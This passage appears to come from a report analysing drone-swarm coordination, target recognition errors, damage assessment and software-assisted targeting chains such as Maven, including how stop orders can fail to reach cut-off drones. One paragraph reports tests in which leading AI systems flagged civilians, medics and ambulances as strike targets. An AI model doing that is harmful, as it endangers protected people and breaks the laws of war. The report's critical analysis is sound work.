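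Drones can also agree on a wrong answer. If only the third drone has flown round the far side of the fire, its estimate of 60 kilometres may be the correct length, and plain averaging would replace it with a worse one. Weighting each estimate by its accuracy would help, provided the drones have realistic figures for their own errors. Averaging suits quantities such as lengths and speeds better than labels, because labels such as "timber lorry" and "rocket launcher" have no midpoint.

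A faulty drone can do more damage than a poor estimate. If the third drone's software freezes and keeps sending 60, the other two reach about 56 and 58 after twenty exchanges and eventually settle at 60. Adding healthy drones to the line would delay this result but wouldn't prevent it. If two drones freeze, at 10 and 60, the one between them settles at 35 and the three never reach a common value. An operator can also use this effect to bring the whole group to a chosen height, by fixing the value on one drone and letting the others converge on it.

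*Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation* (Ben-Ameur, Bianchi and Jakubowicz, 2013) proposes a rule that limits the error a faulty drone can cause. Each drone keeps its original measurement in the calculation, and each neighbour can pull its estimate only with a fixed maximum strength, however far apart the two are. For the three drones at the fire, a maximum of 30 is just enough for them to agree on 30 kilometres when all are working. If the third drone freezes at 60, or even at 600, the other two now stop at 30. That is still twice the average of the two healthy drones' measurements, but the error is limited. The designer has to choose the maximum in advance, and if it is too low, healthy drones with very different measurements will not agree.

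The method in *Average consensus with resilience and privacy guarantees without losing accuracy* (2025) recovers the exact average of the healthy members' values, as long as the number of faulty members stays within a limit the designer has set. It tracks separate versions of the network, each leaving out a different set of members that might be faulty, and picks the version with no faulty members. For 20 drones with up to two faults, it must consider 211 versions.

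### Dividing tasks by auction

Averaging can't determine which drone should search which area. Many systems use an auction for this, in which the prices are only numbers in a calculation. Two drones have to cover two search areas, with these flying times:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Drone 2 | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |

A greedy method picks the shortest flight first, so it sends drone 1 to A and leaves drone 2 with B, for a total flight time of 13 minutes. Sending drone 1 to B and drone 2 to A cuts the total to 10 minutes and gets a drone to each area within five minutes instead of nine.

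In the auction that Bertsekas (1988) describes, bidders without a task bid at the same time, which raises prices, and each task goes to the highest bidder. Both drones first bid for A, the nearer area for each. Drone 1 would lose only one minute by taking B instead, so it bids about one for A. Drone 2 would lose four minutes, so it bids about four and wins. Adding that price to drone 1's time for A gives about eight minutes, so drone 1 takes B, which needs only five. This is the 10-minute plan. Bertsekas notes that such an auction may make the assignment worse before it reaches the best one. An interruption at the wrong moment could therefore leave the drones with a poor plan.

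A basic auction needs an auctioneer to collect the bids. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, removed that need by combining bidding with consensus. In their consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), each drone builds an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle, and bids on them. It then compares bids with its neighbours, which pass on the highest bid they have received for each task. A drone that has been outbid on a task drops it and every later task on its list, because the flying times for those tasks depended on the earlier stops. It then bids again.

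This process settles on a plan within a limited time if each extra task adds less value than the one before, according to *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024). The version that gives each drone a single task matches some greedy methods and guarantees at least half the best possible score. With the two drones above, it would give A to drone 1, whose four-minute flight is the better bid, and arrive at the 13-minute plan. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) attributes CBBA's shortfall to valuing tasks one at a time, and reports shorter total routes when robots bid on groups of neighbouring tasks.

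The best plan depends on what it is meant to minimise, which someone has to decide before the drones take off. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026) simulated four robots that had to visit ten known places. When each robot could plan up to twelve stops ahead instead of one, total travel fell by 19% to 32%, depending on the method. But the longest individual route grew by 46% to 94%, because fewer robots did more of the work. If drones are delivering medicine, for example, reducing total travel saves energy, while shortening the longest route gets medicine to the last person sooner.

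### Radio, navigation, batteries and computing

Every message uses part of a radio channel that all the drones share. In 2000 Piyush Gupta and P. R. Kumar showed how this limits a network of n devices scattered at random, each sending data to a randomly chosen partner with the others relaying it. As the network grows, the data rate available to each device falls roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 drones to 100 would leave each with about 42% of its previous rate. Even with the best possible placement, each would have about half, because the drones use much of their capacity to relay other drones' messages. The result describes a trend in large networks, so it can't predict the performance of a particular radio. Drones that mostly exchange messages with their neighbours avoid much of the relaying, which is one attraction of consensus. Auctions save less, since bids may have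 to spread through the whole group. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes how CBBA's messages can become a bottleneck in large groups or on weak networks.

The size of each message also matters. In a simulated rescue mission in *CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), a message about the state of 30 tasks took at most 568 bytes. Images need far more. The drones in *Omni-swarm* (2021) used cameras and radio measurements of distance to locate one another, and had to exchange descriptions of images as well as flight paths. Their laboratory network carried 4.9 megabytes a second at 22 metres, enough in principle for more than 8,000 of the rescue messages. According to RUSI, high-definition video links can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres, so drones or ground vehicles have to rebroadcast the signal, although newer equipment reaches 10 kilometres and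 beyond. A group may therefore be able to share positions and bids long after it can no longer send its operator a clear picture.

Jamming shortens the range over which drones can communicate. A receiver can pick out a signal only if it is strong enough compared with everything else on the channel. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so if interference forces a receiver to need a signal four times as strong, the usable range halves. The drones can then fly closer together and cover less ground, or stay spread out and lose some of their links. Losing links can split the swarm into groups that cannot communicate with each other, even if every drone can still reach at least one other.

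Drones that lose satellite navigation can estimate their position from their speed, heading and time in the air, but the errors build up. A heading error of one degree puts a drone about 175 metres off after 10 kilometres. Measuring distances to one another, as the Omni-swarm drones did, helps a group keep its shape and avoid collisions, but it doesn't show where the group is on the map. The drones could therefore produce matching outlines of the fire that are all in the wrong place, as with the survey team's drifting reference station. Without the satellites, the drones also lose an accurate clock for their reports.

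Battery life limits how long drones can spend dealing with these problems. A drone that flies for 30 minutes at 10 metres a second needs ten minutes to reach a fire 6 kilometres away and ten to get back. That leaves ten minutes for mapping, and waiting five minutes for a lost link to return would use half of that time. RUSI expects hydrogen fuel cells to increase endurance, perhaps several times over. It also says ground vehicles that can run for scores of hours could launch drones closer to where they are needed.

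Planning takes computing power, which small drones lack. Central control suits aircraft under 50 grams partly because the onboard chip then only has to keep the drone level. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) timed five planning methods for four robots on a laptop with perfect communication. For ten places, the methods typically took between 5 milliseconds and 1.3 seconds to work out a complete plan and confirm that it had stopped changing. For 50 places, they took between 0.15 seconds and more than five minutes. The slowest method, a variant of CBBA, needed only about a quarter of a second of computing for an entire simulated mission when the robots planned two stops at a time and updated their plans on the way. How far ahead a group plans can therefore matter more than which method it uses. Hardware is also improving. According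 to RUSI, the latest compact Nvidia chips process almost ten times as much data as the TX1 of 2015.

### When the network splits

If the link between the middle drone and the third one fails before they exchange anything, the line at the wildfire splits into two groups. The first two drones settle on 15 kilometres, and the third stays at 60. Neither group can detect the mismatch, because it can't reach any drone with a different number. If the link returns and nothing else has changed, the same rule brings all three to the average of 30 kilometres.

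Tasks are harder to reconcile than averages. If a group splits and each half holds its own auction, both may send a drone to the same place. By the time the halves are back in contact, one drone may have finished the job while the other is still on its way. This can happen even when both drones calculate correctly, because each can take part only in its own half's auction.

Liu and Zhang measured the effects in a simulation of drones delivering medicine and food to people trapped after a disaster. In the setting they report in most detail, ten drones had 30 deliveries with tight deadlines. When all the drones could communicate, they used CBBA to complete 82% of the deliveries that could be made on time. Liu and Zhang then limited the radio range to 250 metres, which left most drones out of range of all the others at launch. The completion rate fell to 59% when the drones kept the plan they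 made at launch, but only to 71% when they could bid again during the flight.

With full communication, the best-performing method completed 90% of deliveries by rearranging all the drones' tasks to fit in as many as possible. When radio range was limited, it completed only 25%, the worst result of any method, because its calculations depended on a complete view of the group. Its performance on a reliable network was therefore of little use in predicting how it would perform on a broken one.

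A simple division of territory did surprisingly well. Each delivery was assigned before launch to the nearest drone carrying the right supplies, and the drones held no auctions. They completed 72% of deliveries, about as many as the methods that kept bidding during the flight. Liu and Zhang's method reached 79%. It penalizes distant tasks, so that separated drones tend to stay in their own areas, but lifts the penalty for urgent deliveries that no drone seems to be handling. It also stops other drones from taking over a delivery that is under way or on its final approach. In an easier setting, removing the distance penalty hardly changed the completion rate, but the drones wasted 26.5% more distance because they more often went after the same remote tasks.

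Reconnecting can also make task assignments unstable. When CBBA ran during the flight, drones reassigned tasks a median of 660 times per mission, compared with 19 for Liu and Zhang's method. The count is inflated because a CBBA drone that loses a task also drops every task it added later, but the drones also sent about twice as many messages per delivery, so much of the instability was real. Liu and Zhang's method was robust but required more flying, with its drones covering 105 kilometres in total, compared with about 60 for CBBA with full communication. The simulation also left out competition between drones for the radio channel, which could make frequent messages a bigger problem in practice.

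Drones may miss individual messages even without a lasting split in the network. Lott and Honary compared five planning methods by having four robots try to agree on a plan for ten places before moving, while half of all messages were lost at random. Two methods produced a complete plan without conflicts in all 100 trials, and the other three did so in 35, 18 and 5. One of the two successful methods needed no messages, because each robot calculated the same answer from the same list of places and starting positions. If the robots' lists had differed, the same calculation could have given them conflicting plans.

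The method that succeeded in only five trials did much better once the robots were moving and could keep improving their plans. When the goal was to keep total travel short, it averaged 1.2 repeat visits per ten-place mission across 24 kinds of poor communication, the fewest of the six methods tested. The worst method averaged 3.4. So how often robots agree on a plan before departure doesn't reliably predict how much work they will duplicate later.

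Lost messages do more harm when robots plan further ahead. In Lott and Honary's study of planning depth, losing a quarter of messages increased total travel under one auction method by 20% when robots planned one stop ahead, and by 65% when they planned up to twelve. For another method, the increases were 33% and 78%. With this level of message loss, both methods worked best when robots planned two stops at a time. Lott and Honary suggest that robots with longer plans kept more outdated commitments. A third method, in which each robot predicts what its teammates will do, still benefited from long plans.

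### Stop orders that do not arrive

When a new task appears, some planning methods pause the whole group until every drone has the new plan. Liu and Zhang point out that the signal to pause can't reach drones that are cut off. A person's order to stop can't reach them either, and the consequences of that are more serious.

If each drone misses half of all messages at random, a single stop order has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching all ten drones. Sending it ten times raises the chance to about 99%. But if a hill cuts four drones off from the sender and the other six, the order will reach only those six, however many times it is sent. Testing with random message loss can therefore make a stop function look much more reliable than it would be in a split network.

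An operator who orders a swarm to stop may not know which drones have obeyed. A drone can confirm that it received the order, but the confirmation can get lost too. If the operator hears nothing back, the drone may have stopped but have a broken transmitter, or it may be carrying on because its receiver is broken. More confirmations make a misunderstanding less likely but can't rule it out, which computer scientists call the two generals problem. An operator who can reach only six of ten drones supervises only those six, whatever the display shows for the others, and this affects who is responsible for what the other four do.

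Relaying orders from drone to drone helps if a path exists, but an old instruction to continue may then arrive after a newer one to stop. Numbering the messages lets software ignore the older one. Liu and Zhang similarly use version numbers to prevent outdated reports from reopening finished tasks. Their method also protects a drone's final approach from interruption, which is sensible when another drone is bidding for the same delivery. If a person might cancel the task, though, a human stop order would have to override that protection.

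Designers can also give each drone a permission that expires, so that it stops by default. Suppose a drone may act for two minutes at a time and the operator has to keep renewing its permission. If the link fails, the drone stops within two minutes without receiving any order. A shorter period reduces how long an unwanted action can continue, but it also lets shorter interruptions halt useful work. Designers still have to specify what "stop" means, because an aircraft can't simply switch off its engine in mid-air.

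### Returning, waiting or continuing

Designers must choose in advance what a drone will do when it loses contact, because nobody can give it new instructions afterwards. If it is programmed to return, its operators recover the aircraft and any images it couldn't transmit, but the task is abandoned. A brief interruption could also send an entire group home, and a drone without satellite navigation may not find its way back.

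A drone that loses its link can wait, which makes sense if the link is likely to recover quickly. It stays available for new orders, but it drains its battery, and the other drones may not know whether to take over its work. Drones can also arrange in advance to meet. *Unmanned Aerial Systems for Wildland and Forest Fires* (2020) describes a method in which drones leave in pairs and fly around a fire in opposite directions. At agreed meeting points they exchange what they know about the fire, their routes and the other drones they have encountered. Between meetings the drones have different information, but each knows when and where it can next get an update. The meetings limit the drones' movements, and a drone that fails to appear may have crashed or may just be late.

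Bates and Quick point to large data centres, where engineers already know how to build distributed systems. Those engineers face the same choice. In 2002 Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved that when a network splits, a system can't guarantee both that every part keeps responding and that all parts have the same up-to-date records. Many data systems therefore let only a majority make new decisions, which prevents conflicting records. If ten drones split into groups of six and four, the six could go on reassigning tasks while the four waited. If they split into four, three and three, no group could reassign tasks. Nor could five surviving drones if they still counted five crashed ones as members. The majority rule could therefore leave a rescue team idle.

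Drones that continue without contact get more work done, at least in the simulated rescue. Liu and Zhang argue that keeping every drone in contact would limit the area they could cover and turn some rescue aircraft into radio relays. Their experiments don't test returning or waiting. They score the drones on deliveries completed in time, with no penalty for carrying out a task after a person has cancelled it. Delivering a second package of medicine to someone who already has one wastes little more than the flight, so the results can't show whether continuing would be acceptable when an unwanted action does serious harm.

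The right choice also depends on what the drone is about to do, and one aircraft can follow different rules for different actions. Over the wildfire, a drone that loses contact can keep taking pictures with little risk. If it is also carrying a heavy load of water, its rules might let it keep mapping but not drop the water, because firefighters may have moved into the drop zone since the last update. If the rules do allow the drop, the drone must rely on its own camera and recognition software to detect people there.

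## Recognising targets and judging the result of a strike

A drone that detects people or vehicles by itself uses recognition software, which has learned from labelled pictures what certain kinds of object look like. For each image, the software returns a list of rectangles marking possible objects, each with a label such as "person" or "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The designer or user sets a threshold, and the software discards every detection that scores lower. Over the wildfire, a high threshold would remove most of the warm rocks mistaken for people, but also some of the firefighters in the drop zone.

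### What a confidence score means

A recogniser's score can be read as the probability that it is right only if the recogniser is calibrated. In the example from *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), this means that detections with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) examined software that judged whether a picture contained a vehicle, and found that its high scores were closer to 1, and its low scores closer to 0, than the results justified.

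Engineers can correct the scores by comparing them with the right answers on a set of test images, but the correction depends on which images are in the set. Suppose half the vehicles in the test images were military, and 90% of those that scored 0.9 for "military" really were. The odds started even, so the evidence in the image multiplied them by nine. In a valley where only one vehicle in 20 is military, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 19, a 32% chance that the vehicle is military. A vehicle that scores 0.9 there is probably civilian.

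Recalibrating a detector's confidence scores can give an operator a better idea of how doubtful each detection is without improving the detections themselves. In an experiment with foggy street scenes described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), recalibration made the scores more reliable, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

The software gives no score to objects it misses, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. This matters most when someone wants to know whether a place is empty. According to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), ordinary detectors give no probability that an area is unoccupied, so engineers have nothing to recalibrate. If the rocket launcher stops beside a farmhouse and the software draws no rectangles in the yard, an officer can't tell from that whether the chance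 of someone being there is 1% or 40%.

### False alarms among 1,000 vehicles

Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military. Its recognition software detects 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones. That gives 45 correct detections and about 47 false alarms, so only 49% of the flagged vehicles are military. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that the software labels 95% of vehicles correctly, because that figure includes the roughly 900 civilian vehicles it did not flag.

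Now suppose the software flags a vehicle only if two drones identify it as military. This is a composition rule, which combines several drones' readings into one decision to act. If the drones' errors are independent, both will flag 81% of the military vehicles, or about 40, and 0.25% of the civilian ones, or about two. The share of flagged vehicles that are military rises to about 94%, though the drones now miss nine or ten military vehicles instead of five. But if both drones run the same model and make the same errors, they flag the same 45 military and 47 civilian vehicles, and the share stays at 49%. If their errors partly overlap, as much as in the earlier truck example, the share rises only to 60%.

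The proportion of military vehicles in the area makes as much difference as the quality of the software:

| Military vehicles among 1,000 | Correct share, one drone | Correct share, two drones with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 49% | 94% |
| 5 | 8% | 62% |

The first row might describe an area close to the front, and the last row a road far behind it. A unit that came to trust its recogniser at the front would have little reason to expect the eleven false alarms it would get for every correct detection on the road.

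A team searching for a missing walker might prefer the opposite rule and investigate whatever either drone flags. With the error rates above, two drones that err independently would then miss only 1% of the real cases but raise nearly twice as many false alarms. That trade-off is sensible when checking a false alarm takes a few minutes of flying.

### How often recognisers share mistakes

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used a driving simulator to measure how often a second camera or model is wrong about the same objects as the first. A single model using a car's central camera was wrong about 19% of objects, counting both misses and false detections. When the same model was also given a second camera 30 centimetres to the side, both views were wrong on about 16% of objects, so the extra camera helped little. Using two different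 models on the same image could help more. Closely related models were both wrong on about 15% of objects, while the best pair of unlike models were both wrong on about 7%.

If two models that are each wrong about 19% of objects made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on less than 4%. Even the best pair shared nearly twice as many errors as that, and the related models shared about four times as many. Nagao and Machida note that no voting rule can recover from an error that every model makes. Requiring every model to agree also reduces the number of correct identifications, because five unlike models were all correct on only 63% of objects, compared with 81% for the first model alone.

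Two drones on opposite sides of a valley would probably share fewer errors than two cameras on one car. But a second angle won't help if the model never learned to tell rocket tubes from logs. Models from two companies may also share errors, because both companies may have used the same public dataset or started from the same large pre-trained model. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes both causes.

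Studies of other kinds of AI have also found that different models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two language models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), choosing models from different families changed the rate of shared error by less than one percentage point, a much smaller benefit than Nagao and Machida found. These results can't provide a figure for drones, but they suggest that a buyer should measure shared errors directly instead of assuming that different brands make independent errors.

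### Weather, terrain, camouflage and sensors

The 1,000-vehicle example used fixed error rates, but real error rates change with the conditions. Researchers usually measure detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and combines the share of objects the software finds with the share of its detections that are correct. In a common version, a detection counts as correct if the overlap between its rectangle and the true one is at least half of the total area the two cover.

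*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on footage that none of the models could have seen in training. The test used 3,316 frames of people, cars and military vehicles that the European project STORE had filmed at sites in France and Norway. On the aerial images, the best model reached an average precision of 27% after extra training on civilian drone pictures. Without that training, the best result was 19%. On a stricter measure, which also requires the rectangle drawn around each object to fit closely, no model exceeded 10% for small objects seen from the air (those covering less than about 32 by 32 pixels).

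These figures understate what armed forces could achieve, because none of the models had trained on the military footage. Some detections also scored lower only because the correct rectangle included a tank's gun barrel and the software's did not. But Liezenga and colleagues merged cars, trucks and tanks into one "vehicle" class, which made the test easier than targeting in this respect, since a model could score perfectly without telling a tank from a car.

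Even detectors trained on military vehicles do worse when the vehicles' appearance changes. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle. Its average precision was 86.6% for vehicles without camouflage and 56.8% for camouflaged ones. Adding training pictures with computer-generated camouflage raised precision on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9%, recovering less than half of the loss. Most of the test pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were still plainly visible, so the detector mainly had trouble identifying their type. In a distant view from a drone, it would also have trouble finding them.

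The same software can also perform well in one place and badly in another. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) applied one classifier to 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three videos of the war in Ukraine. It correctly classified 81% of the vehicles in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third, depending on the quality of the video. A single average would have hidden the poor result on the second video. Alblas and colleagues explain that such failures are hard to predict because nobody can test every possible image, and a user who obtains a model from someone else may not know what data it was trained on.

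Performance can fall quite suddenly as the weather worsens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) added ten levels of artificial fog to pictures of drones taken from the ground. The thickest fog cut average precision by 96%, and much of the fall had already occurred in light to moderate fog. Training on foggy pictures improved detection at every fog level but did not prevent failure in the thickest fog, and it reduced accuracy in clear skies by 9.1%. These percentages may not apply to pictures of a truck taken from a drone, but a test with only two settings, clear and foggy, could easily miss the point at which a recogniser stops being useful.

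In that experiment the fog mainly caused missed detections and lower scores. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* likewise reports that a detector trained on one set of street scenes and tested on another failed mostly by missing objects. Missing a rocket launcher means losing a chance to strike it, but missing civilians when checking that none are nearby could get them killed. A recogniser that becomes less sensitive in bad weather may therefore be more dangerous even if it produces few false alarms.

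Infrared cameras work at night, but the images they give the software are inconsistent. Datasets of infrared drone images differ greatly in place, time of day, altitude, weather and camera, according to *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026). Snow and cloud cover also make vehicles harder to detect from drones, as *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes for Nordic conditions.

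Many tests of target recognition don't examine the effect of changed conditions. The dataset in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) has 3,726 samples that combine data from three kinds of sensor, but its test images come from the same collection as its training images. A good score would therefore be weak evidence that a system works on unfamiliar terrain. Surveys for landmines have the same problem, and *SULAND v2* (2026) addresses it with a separate set of test images from changed conditions, which can include different soil, vegetation and light.

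### From an object to a lawful target

Even a recogniser that labelled every object correctly couldn't establish that an object is a lawful target. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object's appearance is a fair guide to its nature, but not to its purpose or use. A civilian pickup carrying ammunition to the front can be a lawful target, while a military ambulance normally can't. The label also may not show which side a vehicle belongs to, since the Russian and Ukrainian armies both use Soviet-designed tanks.

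Suppose five of the 45 military vehicles that the drone correctly flagged are ambulances. The share of flagged vehicles that might be lawful targets then drops from 49% to 43%. Requiring a second, independent drone to agree would remove nearly all the civilian vehicles but leave four or five ambulances on the list, because both drones would correctly identify them as military vehicles. Agreement between drones can correct mistakes about what an object is, but it can't establish whether the object is a lawful target, which neither recogniser was built to assess.

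A person's status depends even less on appearance. The law protects fighters who clearly express an intention to surrender or who can't defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, provided they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Someone the software labels "person with rifle" could be a soldier, a police officer or a farmer guarding sheep. In a thermal image, someone lying still may be hiding, asleep, wounded or dead.

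Software can learn to recognise raised hands or a white cloth, which could be a useful warning to hold fire. But people also surrender in other ways, such as by laying down a weapon and walking slowly towards the drone, and a wounded person may be unable to signal at all. Failure to detect a gesture is therefore weak evidence that someone is still fighting. A person's status can also change within seconds. If an explosion throws a gunner from the launcher, the gunner may change from a lawful target to a protected casualty, but the software's label is still "person".

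Newer AI systems can describe whole scenes, but a system that can recognise an ambulance won't necessarily treat it as protected. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reported on tests by the American company Vals AI in which leading AI systems flagged civilians, medical staff and ambulances as targets. In one comparison, 14 systems received an AI-generated image described once as a realistic scene with wounded people and medics and once as a computer game. Tests on artificial images don't give an error rate for combat.

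A building can be put to a new use without looking any different. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* recounts that after a 2026 strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran, some people blamed AI for relying on old data. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that he had no inside knowledge but thought the attackers had almost certainly struck coordinates they had been given, and that the main problem was how close the school was to a military site. Neither explanation involves a camera mistaking the school for something else, so more accurate image recognition would have helped only if someone had used it to question the target record.

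### What a drone can see after a strike

Analysts assessing damage also have to infer facts from appearances. American doctrine distinguishes physical damage to the target, its loss of function, and the effect on the larger system it belongs to. A drone's camera can often show physical damage, such as a crater, a collapsed roof or a vehicle in pieces. Function is harder to judge, because a launcher with one small hole in its cab may never fire again and one blackened by a nearby blast may still work. To judge the wider effect, analysts would need to know whether the enemy has other launchers and can still supply them with rockets.

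An attack drone that explodes on impact destroys its own camera, so its last picture shows the target before the damage. Someone has to send another drone to see the result, and it may arrive to find smoke. By the time the smoke clears, survivors may have left or been carried away. The camera also can't see people in a cellar or under rubble, so an image without visible casualties doesn't show that the strike harmed nobody.

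Open data on military damage assessment are scarce, but researchers have studied the same problem after hurricanes. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compares the damage labels that people gave 15,814 buildings using drone images with those given using satellite images. The labels differed for at least 29% of the buildings. The two sources produced similar numbers of "destroyed" buildings but differed in the middle of the damage scale. Of the buildings labelled "major damage" from drone images, more than twice as many were labelled "no damage" or "minor damage" from satellite images as were labelled "major damage". Military targets in this middle range are the difficult cases, because they are visibly damaged but may still work.

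When annotators had two satellite images of the same building, their labels differed only 7.4% of the time. An analyst might therefore treat agreement between several satellite images as confirmation, even though all of them missed damage that was visible from a drone. The drone labels may also be wrong, since floodwater can ruin a house without leaving much trace on the roof. Manzini and colleagues had no ground inspections to check the labels against. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, officials in Lake Charles, Louisiana, relied on drone images instead of ground inspections. People mislabelled the damage, so crews demolished houses that their owners could have repaired.

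Software can speed up damage assessment, but it cannot detect damage that the camera does not capture. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, describe the first operational use of automated damage assessment with small drones, after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. They trained the model on 21,716 building labels that people had assigned from aerial images, so it would tend to miss damage that those people could not see from above.

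Errors also accumulate when one program passes its results to another. *Assessing the Benefits of Combining Advanced Deep Learning Techniques* (2026) proposes a system in which a detector draws a rectangle around each building and a second model then judges the damage. If the detector finds 90 of 100 buildings and the second model judges 90% of those correctly, 81 buildings get the right label and nine get a wrong one. The other ten get no assessment, and their absence may go unnoticed unless someone compares the result with an older map.

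### How a wrong assessment enters the shared picture

Suppose a drone attacks a rocket launcher with a type of strike that destroys its target 70% of the time. A second drone then sees smoke. If smoke follows 90% of successful strikes and 60% of unsuccessful ones, the sighting raises the chance that the launcher is destroyed only from 70% to 78%. An operator who has to choose between "destroyed" and "still active" will probably choose "destroyed". Everyone else who uses the map then sees only that label, without the 22% chance that it is wrong.

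If a launcher is wrongly labelled as destroyed, software may remove it from the list of targets, and a commander may send a convoy within range of its rockets. When another drone later sees the launcher, the software may start a new track for what seems to be a second vehicle. The force would then overcount its successes and misjudge how many launchers the enemy started with. A history of each object, like the one Delta keeps, helps to correct this if someone connects the new sighting with the old record.

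Wrongly marking a destroyed launcher as "still active" causes a different harm. This can happen because a burning wreck gives off heat and people moving around it may look like a crew at work. Software may then nominate the launcher again, and a second strike could hit medics, or wounded crew who are no longer lawful targets. Copying a report can make either error look like a confirmed result.

Errors about who was killed can last longer than errors about whether a vehicle was destroyed, because a vehicle wrongly recorded as destroyed may reappear, but a dead civilian cannot dispute the record. Bellini (2026), in *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds*, reported that Russian military channels celebrated a video as the elimination of enemy forces, and that independent monitors later realised it showed a drone attacking a young civilian. Outsiders could check the claim because the video was posted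 publicly. Far fewer people would be able to challenge a similar error on a classified map.

Such an entry could also affect future recognition. Hale (2026) reported in *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* that the company Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of footage from the war to train AI models for drones. That much footage should expose the models to a wider range of weather and terrain, but it doesn't make the labels correct. If the training data label civilians as enemy fighters because a drone attacked them, a model may learn to repeat the mistake, and its test scores will still look good if the test labels contain the same error.

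To correct the record, investigators need evidence from outside the network, such as hospital records, residents' accounts or site visits, and collecting it takes staff. At the end of September 2025, the American military's programme for reducing and responding to civilian harm still had reduced personnel and funding, and the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, had not made a final decision on the programme's future scope (Department of War, 2026).

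## The steps between detection and strike that software performs

Targeting software uses records like these and databases of fixed sites, along with any errors in them. The Maven Smart System is the best-documented example, because Palantir and the Pentagon have demonstrated parts of it in public.

### From nomination to strike

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes demonstrations in which recognition software puts a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The user selects the target, compares nearby aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the attack and watches the result, all in one program. Defense One (2026) lists other staff who take part: a specialist who matches targets with munitions, a lawyer who advises the commander, planners who turn the target database into a war plan, and operations staff who write the orders. American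 policy still requires people to select every target.

The table follows one target through the whole sequence.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What software does now | Error it can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Tracks, images, records of fixed sites | A proposed target | Advises: marks objects for an analyst to confirm | A wrong label or an outdated record |
| Ranking | Nominations, the commander's priorities | An ordered list | Advises, but the order affects what staff examine | A priority that no longer fits the situation |
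| Checks | Location, no-strike list, positions of friendly units | A clearance or a warning | Advises: compares positions and shows alerts | A protected site missing from the list |
| Weapon matching | Target description, available weapons | Ranked options | Advises | A damage estimate for the wrong kind of building |
| Approval | The complete file | Yes, no or a request for more | A person decides | Approval of a file with a hidden fault |
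| Tasking | Approved target and weapon | An order to a crew or drone | Sends the order; some drone groups divide tasks themselves | An order based on an old position |
| Strike | Order and coordinates | A hit or a miss | Helps to guide the weapon | A precise hit on the wrong place |
| Assessment | Images taken afterwards | A label such as "destroyed" | Advises | A wrong label in the shared picture |
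| Repeat attack | That label, the result the commander wanted | A new nomination or a closed file | Advises | An attack on a wreck and the people around it |

Advice can have much the same effect as a decision. If software ranks 500 target nominations and staff have time to study only 50, the other 450 drop out without anyone considering them.

One error can also affect several steps. Suppose the rocket launcher is parked in a barn, and the farmhouse next door has become a clinic since the no-strike list was last updated. The software shows no warning because the clinic isn't listed. It then estimates low damage and recommends a large bomb, as it would for an isolated building. The lack of a warning and the low damage estimate seem to the approving officer to support each other, but both depend on the same outdated list. A missile that flies to stored coordinates can't correct the mistake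 on the way.

### Why repeat attacks accumulate errors

Wrecks wrongly labelled as active can return to the list of nominations, and these mistakes build up if the cycle repeats. Suppose a force attacks 100 launchers and destroys 70. The assessment correctly labels the 30 survivors as active, but also labels 14 of the 70 wrecks (20%) as active. The new list has 44 launchers, 32% of them wrecks.

The force attacks all 44 and destroys 21 of the 30 survivors. If the next assessment has the same error rate, the list shrinks to 16 launchers, of which seven, or 44%, are wrecks. If every wreck that was mistaken for an active launcher is mistaken again, about 27 launchers stay on the list and two-thirds of them are wrecks. The proportion of pointless attacks rises because each round removes active launchers from the list faster than it removes wrecks.

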